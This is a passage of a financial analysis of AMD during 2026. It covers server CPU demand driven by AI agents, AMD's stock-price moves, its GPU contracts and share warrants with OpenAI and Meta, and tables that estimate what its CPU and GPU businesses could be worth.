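A CPU's links to other hardware may also matter. Antonio Costa of Synopsys, which sells designs for such links, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI Is Changing Data Center Architectures* that some customers now need about a hundred lanes (data connections to GPUs, disks and networks), compared with 16 for training. Arm's chip has 96. A host CPU needs these connections more than a sandbox server does, so the best chip for one may be a poor choice for the other.

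### AMD's share of a larger market

Nvidia expects $20 billion in CPU revenue this year and believes it can "more than double" that next year, Martin reports. Intel's data-center revenue, mostly from CPUs, will be about $27.1 billion for the year if Intel meets its fourth-quarter forecast. Together that is about $47 billion without counting AMD, but AMD's market forecast implies only about $36 billion for the whole market in 2026. Either AMD's forecast excludes some of these chips, or the market has already outgrown it. Nvidia's figure may also include the CPUs inside its GPU racks, in which case it depends partly on how Nvidia divides the price of a rack between the CPUs and the other parts.

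AMD could lose market share and still grow quickly. Suppose it had a third of a $27 billion market in 2025, or $9 billion. The table applies different shares in 2030 to AMD's old and new forecasts of the market:

| AMD's share in 2030 | Revenue in a $60 billion market | Growth per year | Revenue in a $120 billion market | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | $30 billion | 27% | $60 billion | 46% |
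| One third | $20 billion | 17% | $40 billion | 35% |
| One fifth | $12 billion | 6% | $24 billion | 22% |

AMD would sell more with a fifth of the larger market than with a third of the smaller one. The size of the market therefore matters at least as much to AMD as its lead over competitors. But the demand that agents add is the easiest for competitors to win. Large AI companies can run new sandboxes on Arm, and buyers of Nvidia's racks get Nvidia's host CPUs with them. AMD's position is safest in the older business software that agents query, where it competes mainly with Intel. Nobody has yet measured how much extra work agents bring to that software.

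## AMD's stock-market value

Jalbout told Papermaster that AMD was worth "nearly a trillion" dollars. At the share price he mentioned, about $500, its market value (share price multiplied by number of shares) was closer to $815 billion. AMD had 1.632 billion shares three weeks after the summit, according to its quarterly report to US regulators, *Form 10-Q* (2026), and almost the same number in April (AMD, 2026). To be worth a trillion dollars, AMD needed a share price of about $613, which is 23% higher.

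The starting price of about $200 is right. AMD bought back 1.1 million shares in the first quarter of 2026 for $221 million, or about $200 each. The price was $143.81 in June 2025, according to AMD's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), so the gain over a full year was about 250%. The Next Web reported that AMD's value had risen by more than 140% in a year, but that is roughly the gain since the start of 2026, when a share cost about $215.

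AMD doesn't appear to have ever named a trillion-dollar valuation as a goal. The trillion dollars in its presentations is a November 2025 forecast of data-center computing sales in 2030 by all suppliers, including Nvidia. Server CPUs made up only about $60 billion of that, or 6%, until AMD doubled its forecast for them.

### Price moves and their likely causes

| Date | AMD's shares | News at the time | Product concerned |
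|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | Up from about $165 to more than $200 | OpenAI agrees to buy AMD GPUs | GPUs |
| 22 May 2026 | Value passes $750 billion | Su expects the CPU market to grow 35% a year | CPUs |
| 15 June 2026 | Value passes $900 billion | AMD begins selling a small desktop computer for AI developers | Neither |
| 21 September 2026 | Up 9.6% to $613.31 | Investors return to AI stocks | Both |
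| 3 November 2026 | Up more than 5% after hours | Third-quarter results beat expectations | Both |
| 19 November 2026 | Down almost 8% | A short seller's report on China, and Anthropic's share listing | Neither |
| 4 December 2026 | Down 8% to about $451 | OpenAI misses its revenue target | Mainly GPUs |

The largest single jump in AMD's value came from its GPU contract with OpenAI. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ put the company's value at $267 billion just before the agreement, and the price rise reported in TechCrunch's *Wall Street analysts explain how AMD's own stock will pay* added at least $57 billion in a day. But Papermaster was explaining AMD's rise over the six months before July 2026. The shares were back to about $200 in early 2026, so the OpenAI contract alone can't explain why they then rose to $500.

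The timing fits his explanation better. Much of the increase came in the second quarter, when AMD doubled its forecast for the server CPU market. In May, Su said CPU demand had far exceeded her expectations from a year earlier, according to Stocktwits' *AMD Soars Past $750B Market Cap For First Time* (2026). However, in AMD's first-quarter results, she attributed rising demand for both CPUs and accelerators to agents.

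Micron's and Intel's shares rose at the same time as AMD's, and Tolomia's *Micron, Intel, and AMD soared last quarter, adding more than $2 trillion* (2026) attributed all three gains to investors looking beyond Nvidia for AI stocks. Intel's gain fits the CPU explanation, because Intel sells many server CPUs and very few AI accelerators, but Micron makes memory, so its gain doesn't fit. A general shortage of AI components would explain all three gains. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Tops $900B Market Cap For First Time* (2026) also mentions a $3,999 desktop computer, but the computer probably added little to AMD's value in June.

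AMD's stock-market value passed a trillion dollars on 21 September. KSL's *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*, a Reuters report, attributes investors' interest in AMD to its move from single chips to complete systems and to growing demand for the CPUs that work alongside GPUs. Intel's shares rose 11.8% that day, more than AMD's, while an index of chip stocks rose 2.7%. This is some evidence that investors were buying shares in CPU makers in particular. But AMD had made no major announcement that would explain the timing, and a fund manager told Reuters that money was moving back into AI stocks generally.

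AMD's value then fell well below $1 trillion. Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, listed three causes for the drop on 19 November, none of which concerned CPUs: the short seller's report, investors who sold AMD to buy Anthropic, and a reversal in the wider market.

AMD's shares closed at $490.43 on 3 December (International Business Times, *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall Hits*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. AMD's shares closed 8% lower the next day (Deutscher, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, 2026). That left AMD worth about $737 billion, less than at the time of the summit, with its shares 26% below their September price.

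AMD's fall after bad news about OpenAI, a GPU customer, suggests that investors value AMD largely for its GPU orders, though some of the loss would probably have happened without that news. Intel also fell 7% that day, and Nvidia fell almost 8% on news of a late regulatory filing. Technology stocks as a whole fell more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

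### GPU contracts and share warrants

The main alternative to Papermaster's explanation is that investors expect AMD to become a large second supplier of AI accelerators. Since October 2025, AMD has signed contracts with OpenAI and Meta, each for up to six gigawatts of GPUs, measured by the power the equipment draws.

AMD gave each customer a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and it earns that right in stages. The first stage requires delivery of one gigawatt of MI450-series GPUs, and the last requires purchases of six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets ending at $600. OpenAI has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use the warrant, which expires in October 2030.

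Press reports about the $600 condition are correct, but the condition applies only to the final stage. Although the shares traded above $600 in September 2026, completing that stage also requires the six gigawatts of purchases.

Meta's terms are nearly the same. AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed in February, describes a second warrant for 160 million shares with the same price, the same six gigawatts and the same final target of $600. The warrant expires in February 2031.

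At $600 a share, each warrant would be worth $96 billion, and the holder would pay only $1.6 million to exercise it. That works like a discount of $16 billion per gigawatt. AMD's other shareholders would bear the discount, because their share of the company would shrink. If OpenAI and Meta earned all 320 million shares, they would own about 16% of AMD.

The warrants are also the closest AMD has come to a trillion-dollar target. At $600 a share, AMD is worth $979 billion on its existing shares and $1.17 trillion with both warrants included. But the contracts use $600 only as a condition for a customer's reward, and AMD has not presented it as a valuation goal. If Jalbout had counted both warrants in full, "nearly a trillion" would have been accurate, because 1.95 billion shares at $500 are worth $976 billion. As of July, however, OpenAI and Meta had earned none of the warrant shares, because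 AMD had not yet delivered the first gigawatt.

Only GPU purchases count toward the warrants, so buying CPUs for sandboxes doesn't help either company earn its AMD shares. But the two explanations overlap, because Helios racks include EPYC CPUs and a GPU contract can therefore also increase CPU sales.

According to AMD, Oracle also chose Helios and planned to start with 50,000 GPUs. AMD (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and several smaller cloud companies among those installing the racks. Wheatley reports that data-center products provided 64% of AMD's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 47% a year earlier.

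Some of the demand for AMD's products depends on AMD's own money. AMD has committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic and has bought $1 billion of new Meta shares. By the end of June it had also guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of data-center lease payments for commercial partners. If AI spending fell, AMD could lose orders and also lose money on these investments.

AMD's revenue for 2026 will be about $52 billion if it meets its fourth-quarter forecast. Jean Hu, its chief financial officer, expects revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027, according to International Business Times. That would add about $42 billion, bringing revenue to about $94 billion.

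AMD also expects its server CPU revenue to double. If it has a third of a $36 billion market in 2026, doubling would add $12 billion, or 29% of the increase. Even if AMD had half the market, CPUs would provide only 43%. Most of the rest would have to come from GPUs and Helios.

### What the CPU business could be worth

If the server CPU market reached $120 billion in 2030 and AMD had half of it, AMD's server CPU revenue would be $60 billion. At a net margin of 30%, its profit would be $18 billion. If investors paid 30 times a year's earnings, the server CPU business would be worth $540 billion.

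Each of these assumptions makes a large difference:

| Assumption changed | CPU profit in 2030 | Value in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18 billion | $540 billion |
| Market of $60 billion, as AMD forecast in November 2025 | $9 billion | $270 billion |
| One third of the market | $12 billion | $360 billion |
| Net margin of 20% | $12 billion | $360 billion |
| 16.3 times earnings | $18 billion | $293 billion |
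| 41 times earnings | $18 billion | $738 billion |
| One third of the market, 20% margin and 16.3 times earnings | $8 billion | $130 billion |

A net margin of 30% is optimistic. AMD's data-center segment had an operating margin of 31% in the second quarter of 2026, but that excludes tax and employees' stock-based pay. Deducting both would leave a margin of roughly 25%, though CPUs may be more profitable than the segment's other products. AMD as a whole had a net margin of 20%, helped by unusually large gains on its investments.

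The two alternative multiples come from KSL. In September, AMD traded at 41 times the earnings analysts expected over the next twelve months, and Nvidia at 16.3 times. Investors pay a high multiple when they expect profits to grow quickly. AMD's growth will probably have slowed by 2030, so its multiple could plausibly fall closer to Nvidia's.

#### How much of the rise CPUs can explain

The same method can test Papermaster's explanation. The rise from $200 to $500 a share added about $490 billion to AMD's value. During those months, AMD raised its forecast of the 2030 server CPU market by $60 billion. If AMD captured half of that increase at a 30% margin, and investors valued the resulting profit at 30 times earnings, the higher forecast would be worth $270 billion in 2030.

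Investors pay less today for value they'll receive later. If they want a return of 10% a year, $270 billion at the end of 2030 was worth about $176 billion in July 2026, enough to explain 36% of the rise. Using a third of the increase instead of half would lower that share to 24%.

Investors may also have become more confident that AMD would gain market share. Suppose that in January they expected AMD to win a third of a $60 billion market, and by July they expected it to win half of a $120 billion market. That change would explain about 48% of the rise in AMD's value, or about 65% at 41 times earnings.

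Papermaster's explanation therefore probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise in AMD's market value, but even under generous assumptions, much of the rise must have other causes. His explanation would account for more of it if investors expected far more CPU demand than AMD had forecast. Some may have, but neither AMD's share price nor its published results are enough to distinguish that expectation from optimism about GPUs.

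#### What GPUs would have to provide

AMD trades at about $451 a share and pays no dividend, so its share price would have to reach roughly $660 by the end of 2030 to give investors 10% a year. That is above the final price target in both OpenAI's and Meta's warrants. If the two companies also completed their purchases, AMD would have 1.95 billion shares and would need to be worth about $1.29 trillion.

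| Part of the business | Value needed at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Server CPUs, on the original assumptions | $540 billion |
| PC, gaming and embedded chips, at their current profits | $105 billion |
| GPUs and other data-center products | $645 billion |
| Total | $1,290 billion |

The second row is these businesses' operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, extended to a full year, less 10% tax, and valued at the same 30 times earnings. The third row is the remainder, which would require about $72 billion of yearly revenue at 30 times earnings and a 30% margin. If AMD had only a third of the CPU market, the required revenue would rise to $92 billion.

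Revenue of $72 billion is about twice the current yearly rate of AMD's whole data-center segment, CPUs included, but it's plausible if the company meets its forecasts for 2027. Hu's forecast implies total revenue of $94 billion that year. Server CPUs would bring in about $24 billion of it, and the PC, gaming and embedded businesses about $19 billion at their current rate. GPUs and other data-center products would make up the remaining $51 billion, and would then need to grow only 12% a year to reach $72 billion in 2030. But OpenAI and Meta each made a binding commitment to only the first of their six gigawatts when they signed their contracts.
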